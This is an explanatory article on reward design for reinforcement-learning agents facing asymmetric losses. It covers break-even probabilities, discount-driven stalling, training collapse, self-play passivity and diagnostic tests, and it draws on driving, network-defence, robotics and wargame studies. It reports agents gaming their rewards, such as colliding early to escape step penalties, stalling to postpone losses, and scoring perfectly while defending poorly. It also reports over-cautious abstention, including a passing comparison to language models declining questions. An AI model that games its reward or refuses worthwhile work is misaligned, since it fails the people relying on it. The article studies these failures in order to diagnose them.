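# Reward shaping and risk-sensitive objectives for reinforcement-learning agents facing asymmetric losses

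## Rewards, returns and unequal losses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, and the system's designers decide what earns it. In many tasks they penalize failure far more than they reward success, often with good reason, since a crash does more harm than a finished trip does good. A program trained on such rewards sometimes learns to avoid the task. Two kinds of technique are relevant to this problem. Reward shaping changes the reward, usually by adding smaller rewards along the way to guide learning. A risk-sensitive objective leaves the reward alone and changes how the training algorithm evaluates the total rewards from its attempts, for instance by using the average over the worst tenth of attempts (a case of conditional value at risk, or CVaR) instead of the average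 over all of them.

### How an agent learns from reward

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes the environment's *state*, picks an *action*, and receives a reward and a new state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (Mohan, 2025) introduces a tennis simulator in which an episode is a match. The state is a list of 18 numbers for such things as the score, both players' fatigue and the length of the rally. There are ten actions, including a flat serve, a blocked return and a defensive lob, and the phase of play determines which are available. In the final version, the reward is 1 plus various bonuses for winning a point, −1 for losing one (or −0.8 after an aggressive shot), and 0.05 for every shot that keeps the rally going.

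A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. It may name a single action or give probabilities, say 70% lob and 30% attacking shot. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Designers often make later rewards count for less, with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

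At γ = 0.99, which is Mohan's setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

Any single return depends partly on chance. The *value function* V(s) is the expected, or average, return when the agent starts from state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Some algorithms, including Mohan's, learn estimates of Q and take whichever action has the highest estimate.

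Policy-gradient methods work on the policy directly. The policy is an adjustable formula, usually a neural network, whose parameters θ set the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. The agent plays a batch of episodes with the current parameters. For each action it took, the algorithm works out which way the parameters would have to move to make that action more likely in that state, and then moves them by an amount that depends on the return G that followed:

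$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, (G - b) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here η is a small step size and b is a baseline, typically an estimate of the state's value. The update makes an action more probable if its return is above the baseline and less probable if it is below.

The size of the return matters as well as its sign. Suppose there is one state and two actions, and the policy picks the first action with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, with θ starting at 0. With η = 0.1 and a baseline of 0, trying the first action once and getting a return of +1 raises its probability from 0.5 to about 0.512. A return of −5 would instead lower it to about 0.438. Practical versions such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) limit how far one batch can shift the policy, but they keep the same basic update.

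Over many episodes, these updates move the agent toward the highest average return. A method that ranks policies only by average return is *risk-neutral*. It ranks a certain return of 0 equally with an even chance of +5 or −5.

### When a failure costs more than a success earns

Losses are *asymmetric* when a failure does more harm than a success does good, both measured relative to the agent not trying. If not trying earns 0 and a success earns 1, a failure earns −L, where L is the *failure penalty*. The losses are asymmetric when L is greater than 1.

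In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared three trips: the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway there, or never leaves its parking place. Almost anyone would rank the successful trip first and the crash last. They would also put the parked car much closer to the success than to the crash, because a missed trip is an inconvenience and a collision can kill.

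Penalties in network defence are harsher still. CAGE 2 is a public competition scenario in which an agent protects a simulated company network of 13 machines from an intruder. According to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), the penalty per turn is 0.1 for a breached user machine, 1 for a breached server and 10 for disruption of the operational server. One turn of disruption is therefore penalised as heavily as a hundred turns with a single breached user machine. The defender cannot earn positive rewards, so a score of 0 means a perfect defence, as *Beyond CAGE* (2022) points out. The rules also leave the intruder a foothold on one machine that the defender cannot clean. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this is meant to prevent trivial defence strategies.

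In this setting, restoring a machine to a clean state carries a penalty of 1, which represents the disruption to the people who use it. An overcautious defender would keep incurring that penalty by restoring machines that nobody has touched. Whether the safe-looking option is to do nothing or to take a heavily penalized action depends on the task, so it helps to establish which applies before calling an agent defensive.

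In a competitive game, the asymmetry can come from the rules. In Ubisoft's team skating game Roller Champions, players must carry a ball past checkpoints before they can score, and extra laps make the goal worth more points. Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, note that a team can lose all its completed laps and checkpoints through one mistake. A team that attempts another lap therefore risks all that progress for a modest gain.

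Their reward also penalized each team whenever the other earned a reward, by the amount of that reward times an adjustable multiplier. With the multiplier at 1, the agents were cautious and never tried for multi-point goals. At one half, they often tried and also defended well. With no penalty, they learned to score multi-point goals very quickly but took longer to learn to defend. Even the full penalty only equalled the opponent's gain, so L in the reward was at most 1. Turnovers were already so damaging under the rules that the agents seem to have become cautious without an inflated penalty.

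### The training reward and the intended reward

The *training reward* is the reward the agent learns from. The *intended reward* represents what the designers want, including how bad a failure is. Designers seldom write down the intended reward, and people can easily mistake the training reward for it.

Knox and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between a "true" reward, which is part of the task, and a shaping reward, which is part of a method for solving it. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 rewarded the agent for behaviour thought to help, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. In the eight of these that they examined most closely, they found no explicit description of which parts of the reward were true and which were shaping.

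The same review tests whether a training reward matches what people want by comparing the return of a trip that ends in a crash with that of a car that stays parked. Of the nine published rewards that allowed this calculation, seven gave the crash the higher return. So a training reward can depart from the intended one by penalizing failure too little, and a designer whose agent refuses to move should remember this before reducing the penalty.

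An agent can also get a perfect return and do the job badly. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained defenders on five different rewards in an abstract network simulator and scored them all on a separate measure, the largest number of machines compromised at any point during each step. This measure includes machines that the defender cleaned before the step ended, which the usual rewards miss. One of the five rewards gave −1 if every machine in the network was compromised and 0 otherwise. In the setting where the intruder moves first and the defender can place decoys, agents trained on this reward had an average return of 0.0, the maximum possible, but left an average of 9.3 machines compromised across networks of 2 to 50 machines. Agents that instead earned 1 for each step with no machine compromised left an average of 0.9, which Bates and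 colleagues calculate to be the optimum in that setting.

When an agent is trained on an altered reward, it is sensible to record the original reward too. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) changed the CAGE 2 rewards for training but still collected the original reward at every step, so the researchers could plot how the agent performed by that measure. This helps only if the original reward is right, which is hard to know when losses are very unequal. When Bates and colleagues tested a simple positive reward in a version of CAGE 2, the intruder gained much less privileged access than under the standard penalties, about 22 instances per episode against 34, but disrupted the operational server about nine times as often, 0.28 times per episode against 0.03. They judge the policy trained on the positive reward to be better aligned with the goals of network security.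 One could reasonably judge the other way if a disruption means a hospital loses its records for a day, and the simulator cannot show which judgment is right.

### Warranted caution and over-defensiveness

An agent that declines to act may be right. Knox and colleagues observe that people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather, and a policy that would probably crash should stay parked too. A cautious policy is an *over-defensive policy* only if it declines attempts that are worth making under the intended reward. An attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above the *break-even probability*, the point at which attempting and holding back earn the same on average. This probability has to be calculated from the intended reward, because almost any well-trained agent would look sensible if judged by its training reward.

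Two versions of Mohan's tennis agent show how much this matters. In an early version, the penalty for losing a point was 5. The agent blocked 87% of its returns, avoided aggressive play entirely and, by Mohan's account, was bound to lose. Such play is too defensive if winning matters at all. Mohan then reduced the penalty to 1 and added bonuses for attacking shots, along with other changes. The final agent won 98.2% of 500 simulated matches against an opponent of balanced skill. It also blocked about 94% of its returns and played defensive lobs for over 60% of its rally shots.

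Whether the final agent is over-defensive depends on the intended reward. If the reward is matches won in the simulator, it is hard to call it that. But Mohan wanted tactics that could carry over to real tennis and to coaching, and by that standard the agent is over-defensive.

Mohan's explanation of the result is less convincing. He attributes it mainly to a reward that penalizes a lost point much more than it rewards a won one. That fits the early design, but in the final one the penalty for a lost point is never more than 1 and the reward for a won point is never less than 1, yet the share of blocked returns is if anything higher than before. A large failure penalty is therefore one of several possible causes of defensive play, and reducing it does not always make play less defensive.

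An agent can be cautious for a good reason and still not do what its designers want. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a realistic crash penalty could leave a learning car stuck. Early in training the car drives badly, so it correctly learns that driving is not worth the risk at its current skill. It then stops moving and never gets the practice that would make driving worthwhile. The fault is in how the training went, and a designer who responds by lowering the crash penalty changes the task to suit a poor driver.

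### The attack-or-hold game

A small game makes these distinctions exact enough to calculate with. The rules are as follows.

- Each episode draws one of ten situations, all equally likely. In the first, an attack succeeds with probability 0.05, in the second with probability 0.15, and so on in steps of 0.1 up to 0.95.
- The agent sees which situation it has drawn and either attacks or holds.
- An attack that succeeds is a win and earns +1. An attack that fails is a loss and costs L.
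- Holding gives a draw, worth 0. The episode ends after the one choice.

Each episode has a single choice, so the return equals the one reward and discounting has no effect. A policy gives the probability of attacking in each of the ten situations. If the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, there are 1,024 possible policies. The agent does not know the success chances at first and has to learn from results which situations are worth an attack.

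The rules deliberately leave the value of L unspecified. Its value in the training reward can differ from its value in the intended reward, and this difference causes much of the trouble with defensive agents.

Two figures describe a policy's observed behavior. The *engagement rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent attacks. The *win rate* is wins divided by wins plus losses, excluding draws.

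The game is easier than most real tasks in three ways. Holding carries no penalty, whereas a car that never moves is a failed product and restoring a machine in CAGE 2 subtracts 1 from the reward each time. The chances of success don't change with practice, which removes the problem of the car that never learns to drive. The game also has no opponent who could notice that the agent holds too often.

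## Why heavy penalties teach an agent to avoid the task

A heavy failure penalty can lead an agent to avoid its task in at least four ways. Avoidance may be the best policy for the training reward. Discounting may make it worthwhile to put off a loss. The agent may stop trying while it is still bad at the task, and so never get the practice that would make trying worthwhile. And in self-play, where an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, both sides may come to prefer a draw. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, more training may help an agent that has barely practiced, but it won't help one that has already found the best policy for its reward.

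### When the reward makes avoidance the best policy

In any one situation of the attack-or-hold game, let p be the chance that an attack succeeds. An attack earns 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so on average it earns

$$p - L(1-p)$$

Holding earns 0. Attacking is the better choice when the average is above 0, which happens when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. It climbs toward 1 as L grows, and fewer situations are worth an attack.

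| Failure penalty L | Break-even probability | Situations in which the best policy attacks | Average return per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 of 10 | 0.05 |

At L = 19, the break-even probability reaches 0.95, the highest chance of success in the game. With any larger penalty, the best policy never attacks.

An agent that follows these policies has learned to maximize the reward its designers gave it. At L = 4, it does so by holding in eight situations out of ten. Whether it is over-defensive depends on the reward the designers intended. If a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, this policy is correct, and an observer who finds the agent timid has underestimated how much harm a failure does. If instead a success and a failure matter equally, and the designers set L to 4 in training just to be safe,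 the agent declines attacks with success chances of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, all of which are worth making. Its policy then earns 0.16 per episode under the intended reward, while the best policy would earn 0.25.

Many tasks pay something other than 1 for a win and 0 for a draw. If a win is worth W and a draw is worth D, an attempt is worthwhile when pW − (1 − p)L is greater than D, which gives

$$p > \frac{D+L}{W+L}$$

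This form shows that a designer can make an agent more or less willing to try without changing L. If holding carries a penalty of 0.5 in the game with L = 4, the break-even probability falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and the agent attacks in three situations instead of two. If the penalty for holding equals the penalty for failing, the break-even probability is 0 and the agent does better to attack whenever it has any chance of success. A penalty for attacking has the opposite effect. At L = 1, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every attack, whether or not it succeeds, raises the break-even probability from 0.5 to 0.75.

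The most extreme case is a reward that penalizes failure and gives nothing for success. With W and D both at 0, the break-even probability is 1, so no attempt can do better than holding. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents to follow rules while they do a task, tested a penalty for violations with no reward for the outcome. Task success fell to zero in every training run, each with a different random seed, while the configurations without a penalty kept making progress. The paper calls this an inaction trap. But an agent that does nothing breaks no rules, and no policy can get a higher total under such a reward, so the agents had found an optimal policy rather than getting stuck on a worse one.

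### Discounting makes delay profitable

Timing plays no part in the attack-or-hold game, but in a longer game an agent can often postpone a loss that it cannot prevent. With a discount factor γ, a certain loss k steps away costs

$$\gamma^k L$$

A penalty L delayed by k steps is discounted to γ^k L, which is about 0.366 L at γ = 0.99 and k = 100. If L is 4, the agent's penalty is 4 for losing now and about 1.46 for losing 100 steps later. Stalling therefore raises its return by about 2.54, more than it would get from two wins, even though the designers may consider the two losses equally bad.

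Stalling can also displace attempts that are worth making. Consider an agent that will certainly lose in 100 steps unless it attacks. Without discounting, it gives up nothing by attacking, however poor the odds, because the alternative is the same loss. With discounting, the value of stalling is −0.366 L, and putting this in place of D in the general formula gives a break-even probability of about 0.51 at L = 4. An agent with a 45% chance of turning the game around would stall and lose. (Discounting shrinks a delayed win as well, so an agent that is ahead has a reason to hurry.)

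One response is to raise the penalty until a distant failure weighs enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calculates how high it must go. In its setting, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses C on every later step. The best policy then takes only safe actions if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards per step, and H is the number of steps that can pass between a fatal mistake and the harm it causes. With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed about 0.11 if the harm comes within 10 steps, 1.7 if within 100, and 6.5 if within 200.

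A penalty large enough for distant failures is too large for near ones. Suppose the true L is 4 and the designers multiply it by 2.73, so that a loss 100 steps away has its full weight. A loss on the next step then carries a penalty of 10.9. The break-even probability for an immediate attack rises from 0.8 to about 0.92, and in the attack-or-hold game only one of the ten situations still justifies an attack.

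Another response is to penalize the agent for each time step. A penalty of c per step adds up to at most c/(1 − γ), which is 100c at γ = 0.99. If a loss is certain, the agent does better to stall as long as that total is smaller than L. At L = 4, the threshold is a penalty of 0.04 per step, above which the agent does better to lose at once.

*Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to reach a target without colliding, and penalized it at every step for accelerating. A penalty weight of 0.0001 cut average acceleration by up to 12% and had no statistically relevant effect on performance, though it hindered early learning. With a larger weight, the agent learned to collide immediately, because a collision ended the episode and stopped the penalties.

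*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) may contain another case. It trained a simulated robot arm to steer its tip between pillars to a goal, with a reward that subtracted the distance to the goal at every step. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and arms trained without an extra reward term that signaled nearby pillars ended up colliding 100% of the time. The paper treats this as a failure to learn, and its main experiments let episodes continue after a collision. The arms may also have been colliding to avoid the penalty for each further step, but the result doesn't prove this.

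A failure penalty that is too small can also lead an agent straight into failure. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a chain of four states in which each ordinary step carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the best policy goes straight there, because the goal is further away. Once that penalty is above 2, the best policy goes to the goal. A designer who reduces the failure penalty to stop an agent from avoiding the task should check that the agent doesn't head for failure instead.

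The behavior of the inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* (2025) is harder to explain. The penalty was the same for a collision as for running out of time, so by the general formula the robot had nothing to gain from sitting out an episode. Yet during training it often rotated in place until time ran out. Discounting could explain this, since a timeout penalty comes at the end of an episode and is discounted more than the penalty for an early collision. It is equally possible that the robot had not yet learned how to reach its target. To correct the behavior, the paper added a penalty for staying within a small area for more than three steps in a row.

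### Learning that stops before the skill arrives

In most real tasks, unlike the attack-or-hold game, the chances of success rise with practice, and an agent only gets practice by making attempts. To see how this goes wrong, take a single situation and let the agent attack with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where θ is its preference for attacking. Its average return is q times the value of an attack. The slope of that return with respect to θ, which policy-gradient training follows, is

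$$q(1-q)\,\bigl(p - L(1-p)\bigr)$$

The last factor is the value of an attack, and q(1 − q) is the rate at which q changes with θ. A beginner with p = 0.3 at L = 4 is far below the break-even probability of 0.8. An attack is worth 0.3 − 2.8 = −2.5, so the average update makes attacks rarer.

With a step size of 0.1, a baseline of 0 and every update at its average size, the probability of attacking falls from 50% to 1% in about 430 episodes. The agent attacks only about 22 times in those episodes, so it gets little practice.

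Whether the learner recovers depends on how fast it improves. Suppose each attack raises p by 0.01. An agent forced to attack in every episode would reach the break-even probability after 50 episodes. The learner needs about 3,500, because by the end it attacks only about once in 200 episodes. Once it breaks even, it starts to attack more often again. If each attack raises p by only 0.001, the learner would need 500 attacks to break even, and by then its probability of attacking would be about $2 \times 10^{-27}$, so in practice it never breaks even.

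Rare attempts also slow recovery. If p rose to 0.9, an attack would be worth 0.5. The slope would then be 0.125 for an agent that attacks half the time, but only 0.005 for one that attacks 1% of the time.

An unskilled agent, such as the learner car that never leaves its parking place, is right to avoid the task for now if its failures do real damage. Its policy is too cautious only compared with what it could have learned to do. In a simulator, where a crash harms nobody, there is little reason to let caution keep it from learning.

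*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a simulated learner that could answer a question or abstain and was penalized for errors. The learner had a 0.9 chance of being right on one type of question and 0.2 on the other. The best policy would have answered 46.9% of the questions. The trained learner answered none of them, even though training included a term meant to keep it near its starting policy. This was a small mathematical model, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but is little evidence of how often it does.

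In a more realistic case, *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button inside a box. The arm received a small reward for bringing any part of itself near the button and a larger one for pushing the button down. It lost up to 0.2 per step, depending on the force, for hitting any other part of the box. One test raised this collision penalty considerably to imitate a poor design choice, but the paper doesn't give the amount. The arm was trained with Domino, an existing method that produces several policies for the same task and pushes them to differ. None of the policies touched the object, and their returns ended near zero.

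Under the same penalty, all the policies trained with Braun and colleagues' own method pressed the button. The method first searches over complete arm movements and keeps those that earn high rewards. The policies then learn partly from these recorded movements, so they have examples of success from the start. Their returns were lower than under the normal penalty but much higher than Domino's.

Even with the raised penalty, pressing the button earned more than staying away from the box, but Domino did not find this better policy. A failure of exploration can explain that result, while the break-even formula can't. The test covered one task with five seeds and compared the researchers' own method with a rival. Without the size of the penalty increase, we can't tell how heavy a penalty has to be before this happens.

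A second result from the same work suggests that even a modest penalty can be too heavy for an agent that explores clumsily. Under the normal collision penalty, Braun and colleagues also tried a version of Domino that explores by adding random noise to the numbers inside the neural network. The noise made the arm hit the box often, and the policies collected so many penalties that they too tended to leave the button alone.

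The comparison between the two methods also suggests a quick test for a defensive agent. A developer can write a simple policy by hand that attempts the task with reasonable skill, or record a person doing it, and calculate the return under the training reward. If that return is higher than the agent's, the agent has failed to learn behavior that would have earned more reward. If it is lower, the reward itself may favor avoidance. Calculating both returns again without the discount factor shows whether delay is responsible. A poor handwritten policy can make a sound reward appear to favor avoidance.

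Examples of success seem to help in other settings too. In *RLVP*, outcome reward plus a penalty did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules. Agents did both consistently when training also included demonstrations of success within the rules, credit for compliance and a gradual change in the weights. As the paper points out, credit can only reinforce behavior that the agent tries. Risk-averse learners that train only on their worst episodes have a related problem, called blindness to success.

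### Self-play and the shared interest in a draw

Self-play adds a difficulty because an agent's opponent is usually about as good as the agent. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning any game that reaches a decision. With L = 1, such a game is worth 0 to each side on average, the same as a draw. With L = 4, it is worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so both sides do better if the clock runs out. Every decisive game changes their combined reward by 1 − L, so any L above 1 gives them a shared interest in avoiding a decisive result.

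The agent still has reason to avoid decisive games as it improves, because its opponent improves too. At L = 4, a decisive game is worth playing only if the agent's chance of winning it is above 0.8, and training against near-copies of itself keeps that chance close to 0.5.

Passive play isn't always stable, because a passive opponent may be easy to beat. An agent that discovers this could, for example, win 90% of its attacks and profit even at L = 4. Passivity is more likely to last if holding is also a good defense, or if both sides stop attacking before either has learned how to exploit the other. Agents can also become passive without an L above 1. Ubisoft's skating agents played cautiously when the penalty only equalled the opponent's gain.

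In *MiniHedgemony*, a student project for Stanford's course on deep reinforcement learning, Wang and Soatto set out to test how unequal rewards change self-play. The project very probably dates from June 2026, although its footer gives the year 2025. The mentors named in Stanford's *cs224r final projects*, which lists the project, match the teaching assistants on the spring 2026 course page, *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and reports for that course were due on June 8.

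The game is a simplified version of Hedgemony, a wargame from the research organization RAND in which players divide limited defense resources among competing needs. An attacker and a defender choose their actions at the same time over 20 turns. Each sees 23 numbers that describe its own position, its resources and some public information, but not everything about the opponent. Wang and Soatto therefore used a version of PPO whose network has a memory of earlier turns.

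Each side first trained for 150 million steps against an opponent that followed fixed rules, to keep two random players from learning bad habits from each other. The two sides then took turns training through self-play. The side in training played against randomly chosen saved copies of the other side, and the program saved a frozen copy of the side in training at regular intervals. For evaluation, every saved copy of the attacker played every saved copy of the defender, and Wang and Soatto recorded wins, timeouts and Elo ratings (a measure of playing strength calculated from results).

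The study compared three kinds of reward. One followed the game's own rules, a loss-averse version penalized bad outcomes more strongly, and an action-cost version penalized unnecessary or expensive actions. The rules, starting conditions and training procedure stayed the same as far as possible.

Under the game's own rules, learning was stable, and later copies consistently beat earlier ones over roughly 50 generations. The attacker's Elo rating rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defender's from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000. Over the period that Wang and Soatto judged stable, the attacker gained about 140 points per 100 million training steps, while the defender gained about 77, with much more scatter. Wang and Soatto think defense is harder to learn because it depends more on what the opponent is planning.

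Under the loss-averse and action-cost rewards, play often became passive and many games timed out. In some runs, both sides learned to protect their scores and avoid damaging engagements. Wang and Soatto plausibly suggest that Hedgemony already rewards caution and preparation, so the added terms counted caution twice. In the break-even formula, the loss-averse reward raises L and the action-cost reward adds a penalty for acting. Both changes raise the chance of success needed to justify an attempt.

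The explanation is more convincing than the evidence for it. Wang and Soatto planned to compare behavior under different rewards only after later copies reliably beat earlier ones, but the runs with unequal rewards never reliably reached that point. They therefore present the instability as their finding and do not claim to have compared finished strategies. Training was also fragile for other reasons. Under an earlier version of their procedure, performance improved, collapsed and partly recovered, until they added a term that kept the policy close to a saved copy. Some of the passive play could therefore come from poor training, and they don't report the size of the added penalties. Their experiment does show two agents becoming passive together, which a test with a single agent could not show.

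### Penalties that did no harm

A penalty can speed up learning instead of causing avoidance if the agent can do the whole task without incurring it. *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025) compared training with and without a penalty on finger collisions. Both versions ended up playing with the fingertips, but the penalized one got there sooner. Without the penalty, the fingers spent much longer forcing their way into the simulated piano, which the simulator's physics allowed. Good playing doesn't incur this penalty, so making it heavier would do little to discourage a skilled attempt. The button-press arm, by contrast, had to reach into the same box that it lost reward for touching.

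A penalty can slow learning without making the agent avoid the task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid to a goal without entering a square of lava. At each step, there was a 25% chance that a random action replaced the one the agent chose. They varied the lava penalty from 0 to 5, and training took longer with the larger penalties. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every step, so standing still to avoid the lava also reduced its total reward.

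## Testing whether a high win rate means the task is being done

In the attack-or-hold game, training with a heavier failure penalty tends to raise the agent's win rate, because the agent gives up its riskiest attacks first. The table lists the best policies for three training penalties. The last two columns give their average intended reward per episode for designers who think a failure is as bad as a success is good (a true L of 1) and for designers who think it is four times as bad (a true L of 4).

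| L in training | Win rate | Engagement rate | Intended reward, true L = 1 | Intended reward, true L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 90% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 95% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.075 |

If the true L is 1, the agent with the highest win rate does the worst job. It wins about 95 times in 1,000 episodes, while the agent with the lowest win rate wins about 375 times. The win rate doesn't show this because it excludes episodes in which the agent holds, much as a language model's accuracy on the questions it answers excludes the ones it declines.

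If the true L is 4, the agent trained at L = 1 is the worst of the three. Each of its 125 losses cancels four wins, and it has only 375 wins, so it would do better never to attack. Setting the penalty too low is therefore also an error, and a 75% win rate can come from the best possible policy or from one that does more harm than good.

### Tests of what the agent does

A developer can start by reporting wins, losses, draws and timeouts as shares of all episodes. The agent trained at L = 9 wins 9.5% of episodes, loses 0.5% and draws 90%, and these shares make it clear that it is not a strong player. Timeouts need their own column, as in Wang and Soatto's wargame study.

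A win rate may also rest on little evidence. At an engagement rate of 10%, 1,000 episodes contain only about 100 attacks, so a measured win rate of 95% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. If an agent never attacks, its win rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so it's worth checking what the evaluation software reports in that case.

Next, the developer can plot how often the agent attempts the task against the chance that an attempt would succeed. Agents with the same engagement rate can produce very different plots. Suppose one agent always attacks in the two situations where success is most likely and never elsewhere, while another attacks 40% of the time in each of the five situations where success is more likely than failure. Both have an engagement rate of 20%. The first agent's plot jumps from 0 to 100% at a success chance of about 0.8, while the second's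 rises to 40% just above 0.5 and stays there. If the true L is 1, the first agent passes up situations where it should attack, while the second picks the right situations but attacks too seldom in them. The first earns 0.16 per episode and the second 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the best policy.

The plot also distinguishes warranted caution from unwarranted caution. If the true L is 4, the jump should be at 0.8, and the first agent is behaving correctly. In a real task, nobody knows the chances of success in advance, and the agent's own record is a poor guide because it contains few attempts from the situations the agent avoids. A developer can get better estimates by running a reasonably skilled policy many times from the same saved situation.

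Two simple policies, one that always holds and one that always attempts, provide a baseline for the trained agent's score. In the game, always holding earns 0, while always attacking earns 0 when the true L is 1 and −1.5 when it is 4. A trained agent that can't beat both policies has learned nothing useful about when to attack. Holding doesn't earn 0 in every task, so the developer has to run both policies to get their scores.

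The comparison also needs a measure that was not used in training, preferably a count of outcomes people care about, such as finished trips or breached machines. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) compared trained network defenders with one that only watched the network. The trained defenders earned far higher rewards but did no better on a separate measure of damage to three critical servers.

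Results against one opponent may not hold against another. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) tested a program that plays Go on a small 9-by-9 board. Three strong versions of its neural network won 49% of their games against themselves and 72%, 81% and 97% against three progressively weaker versions. When they made the program aim for larger winning margins, its chance of winning fell quickly against an equal opponent but hardly at all against the weakest one. Testing only against the weakest opponent would have missed this decline.

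The opponents used to test an agent that may be too defensive should include some that attack and some that wait. An agent that always holds will draw every game against an opponent that waits, which makes it look perfectly safe.

The most direct test is to force attacks in situations where the agent holds and see how they end. In a simulator, a developer can save the situation, let the agent hold in one copy and make it attack in another. The developer should keep the results for each situation separate, because an average can hide situations where the agent should attack. The agent trained at L = 4 holds in eight of the ten situations. In three of those eight, an attack succeeds more often than it fails, so with a true L of 1 the agent should attack there, but the average success rate of forced attacks across all eight is only 40%.

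The closer the success chance is to one half, the more forced attacks it takes to tell the two apart. Estimating a chance near 0.55 to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 attacks, while a few dozen are enough to show clearly that a chance of 0.75 is above one half.

In longer tasks, forcing one action may not produce an attempt, because the agent can retreat at the next step. A skilled policy then has to take over and finish the task. If the unpracticed agent finishes it instead, the result measures its current skill and is weak evidence of what it could have learned to do. Where failures do real harm, this test should run in a simulator.

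### Locating the fault

If these tests show that an agent declines attempts it should make, the quick test suggested by the button-pressing robot arm can help locate the fault. If a competent policy earns more *training* reward than the agent on the same episodes, learning failed, but if it earns less, the reward is probably at fault.

The diagnosis can depend on which competent policy the agent is compared with. Suppose the designers train at L = 4, the true L is 1, and the agent ends up never attacking, for a training reward of 0. A reference policy that attacks in the five favorable situations earns −0.125, less than the agent, which suggests that the reward is at fault. One that attacks only in the best two earns 0.10, more than the agent, which suggests that the learning is at fault.

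The agent did not learn the best policy for its reward, and that policy is itself over-defensive, so both the learning and the reward need fixing. If the designers only lower the penalty, the agent may still never attack, and if they only repair the learning, it will adopt the over-defensive policy. It is sensible to test several reference policies of different boldness, because one that earns clearly more reward than the agent shows that learning fell short. If none does, that is weaker evidence that learning succeeded, because there may be a better policy that nobody has tried.

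If a reference policy earns less training reward than the agent, the developer can't tell whether the training reward is faulty without also comparing the two on the *intended* reward. Suppose L is 4 in both rewards and the agent attacks in two situations. The bold policy then earns −0.125 on both rewards and the agent earns 0.10, so the bold policy's lower training reward doesn't indicate a fault.

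The reverse can also happen. If the designers train at L = 1 when the true L is 4, and the agent never learns to attack, the bold policy scores higher than the agent on the training reward (0.25 to 0) but lower on the intended reward. Training the agent better without correcting L would therefore make it do worse on the intended reward.

### Five rewards for the same network defender

Bates and colleagues published enough detail to apply this test to trained agents. Their abstract simulator, Yawning Titan, links between 2 and 50 machines in a line. The attacker tries to take over another machine in 90% of steps and always succeeds. The defender can scan the network or restore a machine, and in the larger version of the task it can also place a decoy. The attacker moved first in some experiments, the defender moved first in others, and the order was random in the rest. For each reward and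 setting, the researchers trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

They repeated the comparison with four of the rewards in MiniCAGE, a faster and corrected version of the CAGE 2 network. The table gives the largest number of machines compromised at any point in a step, averaged over steps, so lower is better. The abstract-simulator results are for the version with decoys, averaged over all network sizes and move orders.

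| Reward at each step | Abstract simulator, average | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| +1 if none is, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| −1 if all are | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | – | – |
| The same, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The rewards had to differ slightly in MiniCAGE. The positive rewards also required the attacker to be confined to the users' part of the network, and the −1 reward was for disruption of the operational server. The last row is the standard CAGE 2 reward.

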